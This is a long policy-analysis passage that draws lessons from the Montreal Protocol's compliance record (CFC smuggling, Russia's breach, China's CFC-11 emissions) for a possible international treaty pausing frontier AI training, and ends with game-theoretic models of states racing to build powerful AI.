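CFCs were not especially profitable, and the firms that made them knew the most about making similar chemicals. Barrett (2008) observes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the treaty opened new markets for these companies as it closed the old ones. American producers also expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless nearly every country joined.

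European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes before supporting the treaty. DeSombre finds no evidence for this and thinks the research really had stopped. Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, at first resisted controls, as did the British government. By the time of the London agreement in 1990, the company saw a commercial opportunity in the substitutes.

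Some AI companies might profit from a treaty in a similar way. If governments stopped the training of larger models, the leading developers could keep selling their existing ones without paying to build the next generation or fearing that a rival would soon overtake them. But they would have nothing better to sell in place of the banned product, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably object. The companies' savings would also not benefit a government that wanted the next generation for its armed forces.

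### Would states have cut CFCs anyway?

Several economists have argued that the treaty mostly recorded what states already intended to do. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, say it may be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". In later work, which Sunstein cites, they found that many countries had reduced CFC emissions before the treaty took effect and by more than it required. They found that states behaved differently under a European treaty on sulphur emissions, which they studied with the same methods. They attribute the difference to sulphur falling more heavily on some countries than on others, while every country shares the same ozone layer.

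Barrett reached a similar view from theory. No outside power can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two models of such treaties and found that they could achieve little when many countries shared the resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that a treaty among about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from cooperating are small.

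In the FAO report, Barrett concludes that the ozone treaty may not have achieved much more than states would have done separately, despite its many members and strict terms. He argues that the gap between cooperating and not cooperating was probably small. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols on its own in the 1970s, and according to EPA figures, it would gain from meeting the treaty's limits whether or not other countries did.

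The American figures do not support so strong an inference. They show that one rich country had reason to act alone, but the same study projected that half the ozone layer would disappear by 2100 if no other country acted. The treaty could have been superfluous only if many other governments also had strong reasons of their own to act, but European governments were still asking for a freeze when the United States wanted cuts of 95 per cent. Developing countries insisted on more time and on help with the cost.

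Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compare the CFC emissions they would expect with and without cooperation and conclude that the treaty had a real effect. DeSombre argues that firms reduced their CFC use early because they expected regulation, so cuts made before the legal deadline may still have been a result of the treaty.

The sceptics and their critics may each be right about a different period. Before 1987 few firms were looking for substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty gave them a reason to look. Once substitutes existed, most rich countries had little to gain by breaking the rules. The non-compliance procedure operated mainly in this second period, so few rich states wanted to cheat while it was in use, whichever account of the treaty's origins is correct. An AI treaty that copied this procedure would first need something else to reduce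 the temptation to cheat.

### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

In later work, Barrett gives much of the credit to the ozone treaty's threat of trade restrictions. Members may not trade in CFCs, or in products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would therefore lose access to most of the world market for these goods.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) explains why this also matters for members. A state can usually leave a treaty by giving notice, so a penalty for cheating will not deter it if it would lose little by leaving. The worst breach a member can commit is to behave as if it had never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving is also strong enough to deter that breach. Smaller breaches need only smaller penalties.

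Threats to restrict trade often fail because carrying them out hurts the states that do so. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reason to impose it. Without it, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have borne the costs of their cuts while world output stayed high. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption, which gave exporters good reason to persuade their customers to join. The parties considered extending the ban to goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics. Experts judged this impractical. Barrett reports that, as of 2008, members had never had to impose the trade restrictions.

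If he is right, copying the non-compliance procedure alone would leave out the threat that allowed it to be mild. Members of an AI treaty could threaten to withhold advanced chips, and they would have a motive to do so, since each chip sold to a country outside the treaty might help that country overtake them. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main processor component of all such chips. The threat would work best against countries that depend on imports, and much less well against a country that made its own chips or already had a large stock.

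Barrett's argument also depends on members being able to see the breach. An outsider that races does so openly, and its rivals will race too, but a member that races in secret gains T because its rivals are still holding back. A threat that keeps states from leaving an AI treaty might therefore be too weak to stop them from cheating while remaining members.

The treaty also paid poor countries to comply through the Multilateral Fund, which covers their extra costs, such as the difference in cost between an old production line and one that works without CFCs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett says the payments made the trade threat fair to countries that had done little to cause the problem. But he doubts that payments alone could sustain such a treaty, because they replace the problem of enforcing cuts with the problem of making rich countries pay.

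DeSombre describes two features that helped with this second problem. Much of the money was spent on equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in rich countries, so donors recovered part of it. The Fund's governing committee was also willing to refuse requests. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme proposed by the agencies running the projects because the plans were confusing and overlapped.

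The Fund could work this way because engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can make a similar estimate for giving up a chance of military dominance. A fund for AI might pay for monitoring equipment in data centres or compensate a country for closing one, which would help a state whose only difficulty was money.

### Raising output before the baseline

States may also try to improve their position before a treaty begins. The ozone limits were percentages of each country's production and consumption in 1986, so a country that produced more that year could produce more later. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) examines whether producers exploited this.

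World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by an average of 3.54 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.15 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, when negotiations were in progress. Economic recovery could explain some of the rise, so the researchers controlled for national income and the price of oil, a raw material for CFCs. They treated the United States and the rest of the world as two players, each choosing its output partly in response to the other's, and tested whether the responses changed once talks began. They found that the two sides changed their behaviour in different ways and the net effect was higher world output.

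The evidence is thin because the last period contains only five years and the researchers could not separate European producers from Japanese ones. Still, the finding is some evidence against the idea that states had nothing to gain from using more CFCs, since at least some producers apparently wanted to be able to keep making them.

An AI treaty would give developers a stronger reason to hurry. If the treaty set each country's limit as a share of its existing computing power, governments would build data centres before signing. The fixed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft is the same for everyone, so it would remove that incentive. But if the treaty let companies keep using models trained before the ban, they would rush to finish the largest models they could before it took effect.

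### Comparing the CFC market with the AI market

In 2025 Scher compared a CFC market of about $10 billion at the time of the Protocol with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The second figure is about 400 times the first, but they measure different things. The $10 billion is one year's sales, while the $4 trillion is the total price of Nvidia's shares, which reflects the profits investors expect over many years.

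Nvidia reported sales of somewhat over $200 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, mostly from data-centre chips. That is about 20 times Scher's figure for CFCs. Prices have nearly tripled since 1987, so adjusting for inflation reduces the ratio to about 7.

However, $10 billion is probably too high for sales of the chemicals themselves. According to the OECD review, American industry used a third of the world's CFCs, and American companies sold just over $500 million worth a year. World sales would then have been around $1.5 billion a year, or a little over $4 billion in today's money, which makes Nvidia's sales nearly 50 times as large. Scher's rough estimate is that the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude larger (some 30 times), which falls between these two estimates.

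None of these ratios measures what a state would lose by complying. Countries that gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators and paid the difference in price between the old chemical and the new one, plus the cost of changing equipment. The corresponding loss for AI is the difference in value to states between unrestricted AI and the AI that a treaty would still allow.

### What a pause would forgo

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between two states, distinguishes two rewards from AI research. Ordinary advances bring benefits as they arrive, for example in industry or defence. The first state to reach "transformative" AI also wins a large prize, and the other state suffers a loss.

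A simple calculation with invented growth rates gives an idea of the first reward. American output is about $30 trillion a year. Suppose each year's new models would raise it by 0.5 per cent, and the country pauses for three years but keeps using the models it has. It loses 0.5 per cent of a year's output in the first year, 1 per cent in the second and 1.5 per cent in the third, or about $900 billion in all. If progress then resumes at its old speed, output stays 1.5 per cent lower than it would have been, which costs a further $450 billion a year until the country catches up.

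If growth from new models were 0.1 per cent a year, the three-year loss would be $180 billion, and at 3 per cent it would be $5.4 trillion. The lower figure is nearly three times the EPA's estimate for CFCs, which is a little over $60 billion in today's money and covers a much longer period.

A costly pause could still be worthwhile. If a government valued avoiding a catastrophe at ten years of national output, a $900 billion pause would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. People disagree about whether a pause would reduce the risk that much. The EPA and the White House economists both found that the benefits of controlling CFCs greatly exceeded the costs, while Scher concedes that not everyone yet regards AI as dangerous.

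The prize for coming first hardly affects this calculation, because a mutual pause postpones it for both sides. But it does affect the decision to cheat, so a government might sincerely think a pause is worth $900 billion, sign the treaty, and still be tempted by a gain from cheating many times larger than that.

### Possible substitutes for frontier AI

A substitute for CFCs had to do the same job without damaging the ozone layer. Frontier AI has commercial uses, such as writing software or answering customers' questions, and it may also have a strategic use in making its owner more powerful than its rivals. A substitute that served only the commercial uses would lower the cost of complying with a treaty but leave most of the incentive to cheat.

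Developers could build narrow systems, each trained for a single task such as predicting protein shapes or reading medical scans. These can replace frontier models where the task is well defined and data are plentiful, but they are poor replacements for a general assistant. Some narrow systems also have military value, for instance in guiding drones. A state could keep those under a treaty that restricted only general models, which might make restraint easier to accept, but they would not provide the benefits the state hoped to get from a system that could outthink its rivals in every field.

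In August 2025, Scher suggested that a treaty might ban large training runs but allow companies to keep running existing models and conduct small experiments. This would preserve most of the commercial service from the day the treaty began, and it may be the closest thing to a cheap substitute. He assumed that nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, and said that the line between permitted and banned activity would have to move if somebody had. Permitting stronger models would reduce the economic loss from a pause, but those models could do more harm and give more help to a secret project.

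Freezing the models would also preserve the ranking of the states that own them. The leading state might welcome this, but a state in second place would have to accept a lasting disadvantage, and even full access to today's models would not make up for it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, has proposed a design called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would have no goals and take no actions. If it worked, it could speed up research in medicine and other sciences, but companies that wanted software to carry out tasks by itself would have to go without it.

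Of the candidates, Scientist AI could come closest to replacing the strategic capability, which is also its weakness. A government could ask it how to design a weapon or defeat an enemy's defences, and its own staff could act on the answers. The design addresses the danger that people lose control of AI, but does much less to prevent one state from using AI to dominate the others. A lead in Scientist AI might itself be worth cheating for, and a treaty would then have to limit Scientist AI too, much as the ozone treaty later restricted the HCFCs that had replaced CFCs.

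Another possibility is benefit sharing, in which the leading AI states give others cheap access to models or computing power, or part of the profits. It resembles the Multilateral Fund and could bring in countries that mainly want better hospitals, schools and businesses. But it replaces only the commercial service that AI provides, and it offers little to the United States and China, which would be the donors.

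Stafford and Trager explain why paying the closest rival to stop racing tends to fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer threaten it. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and go on racing.

One proposal is for the leader in AI to share knowledge with the laggard. The laggard would agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader would hand over other discoveries, perhaps all its research up to a certain date. The laggard would save the cost of repeating the work and avoid the leader's mistakes, because the leader would have already tested what it shares. The leader would face less pressure to deploy new systems before it understands them. It would also have a continuing reason to keep its promise, because the shared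 knowledge would keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader broke it.

In the model, whether such a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When ordinary advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When ordinary advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is large, a deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to be a real threat. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Deals can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

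Stafford and Trager compare their proposal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint.

Unlike benefit sharing, sharing knowledge gives the laggard some strategic capability as well as commercial benefits. But it leaves the largest prize to the leader, which may continue towards transformative AI while the laggard holds back. If that prize were lasting dominance, the laggard would be accepting help now from a state that might later control it. The shared knowledge would also leave the laggard with less work to do if it decided to cheat in secret. Although the proposal resembles the ozone treaty's technology transfers, it depends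 on a threat, because the leader keeps sharing only as long as the laggard could return to the race.

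## Case records: who broke the ozone rules and what was done

Most of the evidence on how the ozone treaty deals with incentives to cheat comes from places where breaking the rules was still profitable. In the mid-1990s, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for giving up CFCs. Around the same time, smugglers sold CFCs in the United States and Europe for many times what they had paid. After 2012, factories in China secretly went back to CFC-11, which every country should have stopped making by 2010.

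### The Committee's early cases

Victor reports that in 1993 the Implementation Committee invited nine governments that had persistently failed to submit their data to explain themselves. Six attended, and five of those brought the missing data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Mauritania complied only after the parties threatened to cut off its money from the Multilateral Fund, and then almost immediately. Victor concludes that polite questioning worked better when it was backed by a threat.

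The Committee checked whether governments had reported, but hardly ever whether their reports were true. In 1995 Kuwait and Lebanon were about to lose the privileges of developing countries because they used too much of the controlled chemicals per person. Both revised their data, which put them back under the threshold. Kuwait blamed a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the estimate of its population. They may well have been right, but a government trying to hide excess consumption could have revised its data in the same way.

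### Russia: a breach announced in advance

In October 1994, about fifteen months before industrialised countries had to give up CFCs, Russia warned the other parties that it might miss the deadline, so nobody had to detect its breach. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine asked for relief together, hoping for a five-year grace period.

According to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), Russia could restrain its industry, import expensive substitutes that it could not yet make, or break the treaty. It had previously stayed within its limits only because the Soviet economic collapse had cut output. Breaking the treaty would save Russia the cost of new equipment and let its producers keep earning foreign currency from CFCs.

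Russian officials argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse excused them in any case. But Russia had ratified the stricter 1990 terms within a month of the Soviet Union's end. Werksman concludes that Russia raised these arguments to win sympathy, not to get out of the treaty. If it had left, it would have lost export markets and the goodwill of rich countries on which it depended.

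The Committee had no power to extend a deadline and did not try to. It treated the joint statement as a set of self-reports, asked Belarus, Russia and Ukraine for plans to return to compliance, and found the first versions inadequate. Russia had ignored repeated requests for basic figures on its past use of the chemicals, and supplied them only when the Committee would not approve its plan without them. According to Victor, many observers still privately doubted the Russian data, and nobody could check it independently.

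The worst quarrel was over exports. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, which the parties adopted in December 1995, allowed Russia to sell controlled chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, as long as those buyers did not resell them. The parties had not agreed on text about direct sales to developing countries. Some of those countries competed with Russia for the same customers and wanted a wider ban. Werksman doubts whether the parties imposed a ban. Russia accused the parties of choosing the harshest measure before trying milder ones, and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that under the parties' usual practice a single objection did not prevent a consensus. Russia protested, but early in 1996 it reported new controls on its exports.

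Russia was too industrialised to draw on the Multilateral Fund, so its money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF divided the grants into three instalments, each with conditions, and asked for the Committee's opinion before approving more. Developing countries resented the arrangement. Russia owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million, and one critic in Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva* found it ironic that a country that should have been paying into the Fund was receiving money while refusing to comply.

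Russia reported consumption of 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals for 1996, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, when its limit was zero. The parties recorded the breach, and in 1998 they accepted a schedule under which Russia would finish phasing out the chemicals by June 2000. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, the other parties would treat Russia like a member in good standing while it kept to the schedule, and would consider cutting off its trade in CFCs if it did not.

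Russia did not keep to its phase-out schedule. Its factories made about 14,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1998, 19,000 in 1999 and 29,000 in 2000, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The Bank explains that Russian firms put off switching to substitutes while CFCs were cheap, and that producers kept supplying CFCs because the chemical industry had few other sources of income. Some producers may also have been stockpiling before production ended. The factories closed on 20 December 2000. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, adopted after the closure, the parties noted that Russia had missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000, but they imposed no penalty. A year later they commended Russia for its efforts.

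Ten governments and the GEF had paid about $26 million for the closure, most of it as compensation for the seven enterprises that made the chemicals. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the companies received the money only after inspectors had confirmed that the plants were shut, and that the World Bank would monitor the sites for five years. At $2 a kilogram, which Chinese exporters charged for CFC-12 in the late 1990s, Russia's output in 2000 would have sold for roughly $58 million, so the donors ended production permanently for less than half the value of one year's output.

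Russia's treatment is probably best described as "conditional assistance". Pressure had some effect. The Committee obtained data by refusing to approve a plan without it, and the dispute over exports led Russia to tighten its controls. But production still doubled in the two years after the formal warning of 1998. The producers stopped because they were offered money that they could collect only by closing, and they wanted the money more than they wanted to keep making CFCs. The government had also banned production from the same date, so it might eventually have closed the plants without the payments, though its earlier missed deadlines are a reason to doubt this.

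### Smuggling into the United States and Europe

While the Committee was discussing Russia's plan, traders were selling Russian CFCs in Miami. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, so the chemicals were cheap there but scarce in rich countries. The Minnesota Daily reported prices below $2 a pound in India and Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. In 1995 a legal 30-pound tank cost about $250 in the United States, more than half of it tax.

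Most smugglers relied on false paperwork. They declared that a cargo was only passing through the United States on its way to Latin America, then sold it in Florida. They also labelled new CFCs as recycled, since the treaty left trade in recycled material largely unrestricted. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that runs undercover investigations, describes a British firm that got a European licence to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia in 1995. The quantity was implausible because Russia had no programme to encourage recycling and was still making new CFCs.

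CFC smuggling showed up in market prices before customs officers found it. DuPont noticed in about 1994 that CFCs were selling in the United States for less than any honest producer could have charged. Duncan Brack, a British researcher quoted in Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, observed that the price of CFC-12 had risen three- or fourfold in Europe since the phase-out, compared with twelvefold in the United States. Europe had banned production a year before the United States, so its price should have risen at least as much unless extra supplies were coming in.

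Estimates of the volume of illegal trade vary widely. American authorities put illegal imports of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995 at 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes. Industry analysts thought that Europe's black market handled 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1997 the Environmental Investigation Agency put the figure at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says*.

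The American government responded quickly and harshly. Customs, tax and environmental officials worked together on enforcement. In January 1995 federal prosecutors announced what they believed was the first indictment for smuggling CFCs under the Clean Air Act, over a shipment of 100 tons (U.S. Department of Justice, *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*). Later that year a jury convicted the manager of a Florida shipping firm who had falsified records for more than 3,000 tonnes, worth about $52 million at retail, and she received five years in prison. Between 1998 and mid-2003 American courts convicted 119 people of smuggling these chemicals, sentenced them to a total of 76 years in prison, and ordered $70 million in fines and restitution.

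Prison mattered because seizures alone could not have made smuggling unprofitable. Leaving aside freight and bribes, a trader who bought at $2 a pound and sold at $13 would lose money only if customs officers seized more than about 85 per cent of what he shipped. American officials told reporters that they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in all, while some 20 million had crossed the border in the previous year alone, so they were catching well under a tenth.

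European penalties were much lighter. The best-known case concerned Taifun, a small German firm that bought CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and could sell it for $35 as recycled stock from German army stores. A Belgian customer became suspicious when a delivery arrived in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests showed that the gas was too pure to be recycled, and the customer went to the authorities. By then Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons over about three years. At those prices, the CFCs alone would have sold for about $21 million more than they cost. In 2001 a court gave the director a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1 per cent of that margin.

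Diplomats responded to the illegal trade more slowly than the police did. Victor notes that the Implementation Committee had not dealt with it by the end of 1995. Only in 1997 did the parties agree that every country must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* calls their response slow and ad hoc, and puts the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at 20,000 tonnes a year. Licences did not stop a determined exporter. In 1997 a company in the Chinese port of Ningbo told the agency's undercover buyers that it could make new CFC-12 less pure so that it would pass as recycled. In 2005 the company, which had changed its name and used up its export licence, offered to ship the same chemical in packaging for a legal substitute.

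The Florida case alone cost the US Treasury about $32 million in lost tax, and firms that had invested in substitutes pressed for action. The non-punitive procedure played almost no part in curbing the smuggling. Where smuggling declined, it did so because of criminal prosecutions, European bans on CFC use that left buyers with no legal excuse, and later the closure of the factories that supplied the trade.

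### CFC-11 after 2012

The best evidence of a breach that the offenders tried to hide comes from air samples. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and a separate international network measure CFC-11 at remote stations. CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, so its concentration should decline at a predictable rate if emissions fall steadily. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

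Old refrigerators and insulation still leak CFC-11, and changes in the winds can alter readings on the ground. Montzka and colleagues found that the winds could explain part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline but not all of it, and that the old stock would have had to start leaking much faster for no obvious reason. They concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again. Readings in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia, but the researchers could not identify a country.

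Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) estimated emissions from eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*. They used measurements from stations on Jeju, a South Korean island, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. The CFC-11 concentration at a station jumps above the background level when the wind blows from an area with large emissions. The team used weather models to trace the air back over the land it had crossed, then worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the jumps. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

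That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The origin of the rest remains uncertain, because the stations were downwind of only part of the world. They detected emissions well from eastern China, Korea, Japan, western Europe and parts of North America and Australia, but poorly or not at all from western China, most of India, Africa and South America. A factory in a poorly covered region could add to the global total without anyone knowing where it was, so it ran less risk of exposure than one upwind of a station.

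Before scientists had finished mapping the emissions, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that staff at 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make polyurethane foam, the rigid insulation in buildings and refrigerators. The staff said CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, and made better foam. China was also reducing supplies of HCFC-141b under the ozone treaty, which made illegal use of CFC-11 more attractive.

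A court case gives some idea of how little a firm could gain. In March 2020 a court in Deqing, in eastern China, convicted an insulation company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019. The court put the company's illegal gains at around 1.4 million yuan, or about $240 a tonne. Taifun's margin on CFC-12 was more than a hundred times as large. The court confiscated the gains, fined the company 700,000 yuan and sent its head to prison for ten months. The confiscation and fine would deter a company that cared only about money only if the chance of conviction was above two in three. The chance was far lower for most of the decade, and some firms kept buying CFC-11 after the scandal made international headlines.

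The Chinese government denied that the problem was as large as the campaigners claimed, but it sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies in 2018. They reported finding CFC-11 at only about ten. Police shut down several illegal production sites over the next two years, and the government promised new testing laboratories and monitoring stations. The Meeting of the Parties discussed the emissions in 2018 and 2019, asked its expert panels for reports and urged countries to share information, but it did not formally find China in breach.

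Emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to roughly the level of 2008–2012, according to a second paper by Montzka and colleagues, *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (2021). *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China*, by Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021), traced about 60 per cent of the fall to eastern China, though with a wide margin of error. The timing suggests that exposure and the crackdown worked, but it does not show which mattered more. Foam made during the illegal years will go on leaking CFC-11 for decades.

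### HFC-23

Measurements of HFC-23 give less reason for confidence. This gas forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, and it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it, but this costs money and earns them nothing. A 2016 amendment to the Protocol requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable from 2020, and China and India announced programmes to do this earlier. Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut world emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that emissions rose instead, reaching a record of nearly 16,000 tonnes in 2018.

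Ben Adam and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 Do Not Reflect Commitments Made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that HFC-23 emissions had since fallen from about 17,000 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still far above what countries' reports implied. Factories may have switched off their incinerators or made more HCFC-22 than they declared. In either case, governments passed on wrong figures, whether or not they knew it. The mismatch persisted for years after scientists knew about it, so detection alone was not enough to end it.

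### Cheating by firms and cheating by governments

A party's limits under the ozone treaty cover everything made on its territory, so a government can be in breach because of factories it doesn't know about. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) therefore describes the CFC-11 production as a violation of China's commitments. But nobody has produced evidence that the central government wanted it. The government had taken money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC industry, and it gained almost nothing when a foam maker saved a few hundred dollars a tonne. Local officials may have ignored the production to protect jobs, which would be a failure of control rather than a national policy.

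Even weak commitments seem to influence a government that has little to gain. Lundberg and colleagues found that countries tended to use more ozone-depleting chemicals when they signed regional trade agreements, though their use stayed within the treaty's limits. The rise mostly disappeared if the agreement included a promise to control these chemicals, whether or not the other side could enforce that promise through the agreement's dispute procedure. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view of how states behave, at least for states that were already well within the treaty's limits.

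None of these cases involved a government that secretly broke the rules for an advantage it meant to keep. Russia's government came closest. It knowingly let production continue past the deadline, but it announced the breach more than a year ahead because it wanted money and more time. The American authorities were pursuing the smugglers. The Chinese government had the power to stop the cheating, and it had a reason to do so once the cheating became public.

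The CFC-11 case is the most useful comparison for thinking about a state that wanted to cheat for strategic gain, and it is partly encouraging. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could track emissions from Chinese factories without China's permission. A treaty that relied on self-reporting would have missed those emissions, because China's official figures showed nothing wrong. A hidden training run releases no such gas, so an AI treaty would need some other sign that outsiders could observe.

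But the air samples narrowed the source only to a group of provinces. Finding and closing the plants required undercover buyers and then the Chinese police. If the plants had belonged to a secret state programme, the buyers would have been in much greater danger and the police would have been protecting it. The Implementation Committee, which cannot investigate inside a country uninvited, could have done little more than ask for an explanation.

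The delay would matter even more under an AI treaty. Emissions began to rise after 2012, the first paper appeared in May 2018, the second located the main source a year later, and emissions were back to their old level in 2019. Cheating on this scale went on for about five years before the first paper reported it, and for six or seven before it largely stopped. The ozone layer could withstand that because it responds slowly and the extra chlorine was small compared with what was already there. Two AI powers whose capabilities are months apart could not wait nearly as long to find and stop cheating.

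It is also unclear what the other parties could offer a state with a hidden AI project to make it stop. Seven Russian companies stopped making CFCs for about $26 million because they had no better use for ageing plants in a shrinking market. A government that believed its project would let it dominate its rivals would not give it up for any sum that donors could pay.

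## Models and experiments on AI races: when a state would gain by cheating

A government that hides an AI project from its treaty partners must weigh the prize for winning against the chance that the project ends in disaster. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically since at least 2013. Most of the models describe a race with no treaty, but researchers can also use them to calculate how much a country would gain by racing while its rival holds back, which is its incentive to cheat.

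### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

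A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which makes the race winner-take-all.

The model does not include a treaty, but one can be added by assuming that two teams agree to take full precautions, which is a safety level of 1. Assume also that the maximum capability is 1 and that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. At an enmity of 1, each team has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 67 per cent. If it wins, its AI has an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.54. The teams therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because if both lower their safety until neither can gain by lowering it further,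 they end up at a safety level of 0.5 and expect only 0.25 each. At an enmity of 0.5, a team that loses to a careful rival still gets half the value of winning, and neither team gains by cheating on the agreement.

Those figures and the table below are original calculations from the model's formulas. The table gives the chance of disaster when there is no agreement and the maximum capability is 1.

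| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivalry makes disaster more likely, as expected, and in this model extra teams do too. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that ignorance is safest. Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. The team behind can win only if its safety is at least 0.2 below the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2, because its rival would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up and would gain nothing by winning. The leader wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

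This is awkward for anyone designing a treaty, since inspectors who check for cheating will also learn how close the two sides are.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add "decisiveness", which sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. By their formula, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10, and 99 per cent if it is 50.

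They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. They also qualify the earlier result about information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. On balance, a race is less risky when all states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high.

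So openness might help two AI powers if luck still matters a lot, and harm them if a lead of a few months decides the race. But neither model includes a treaty. Under a treaty, openness could also expose cheating, which may well matter more than its effect on how hard the two sides compete.

When the United States was developing the atomic bomb, it did not know how far Germany had got with its own, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as part of the reason it put speed before safety. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

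### RAND's models of the race to general AI

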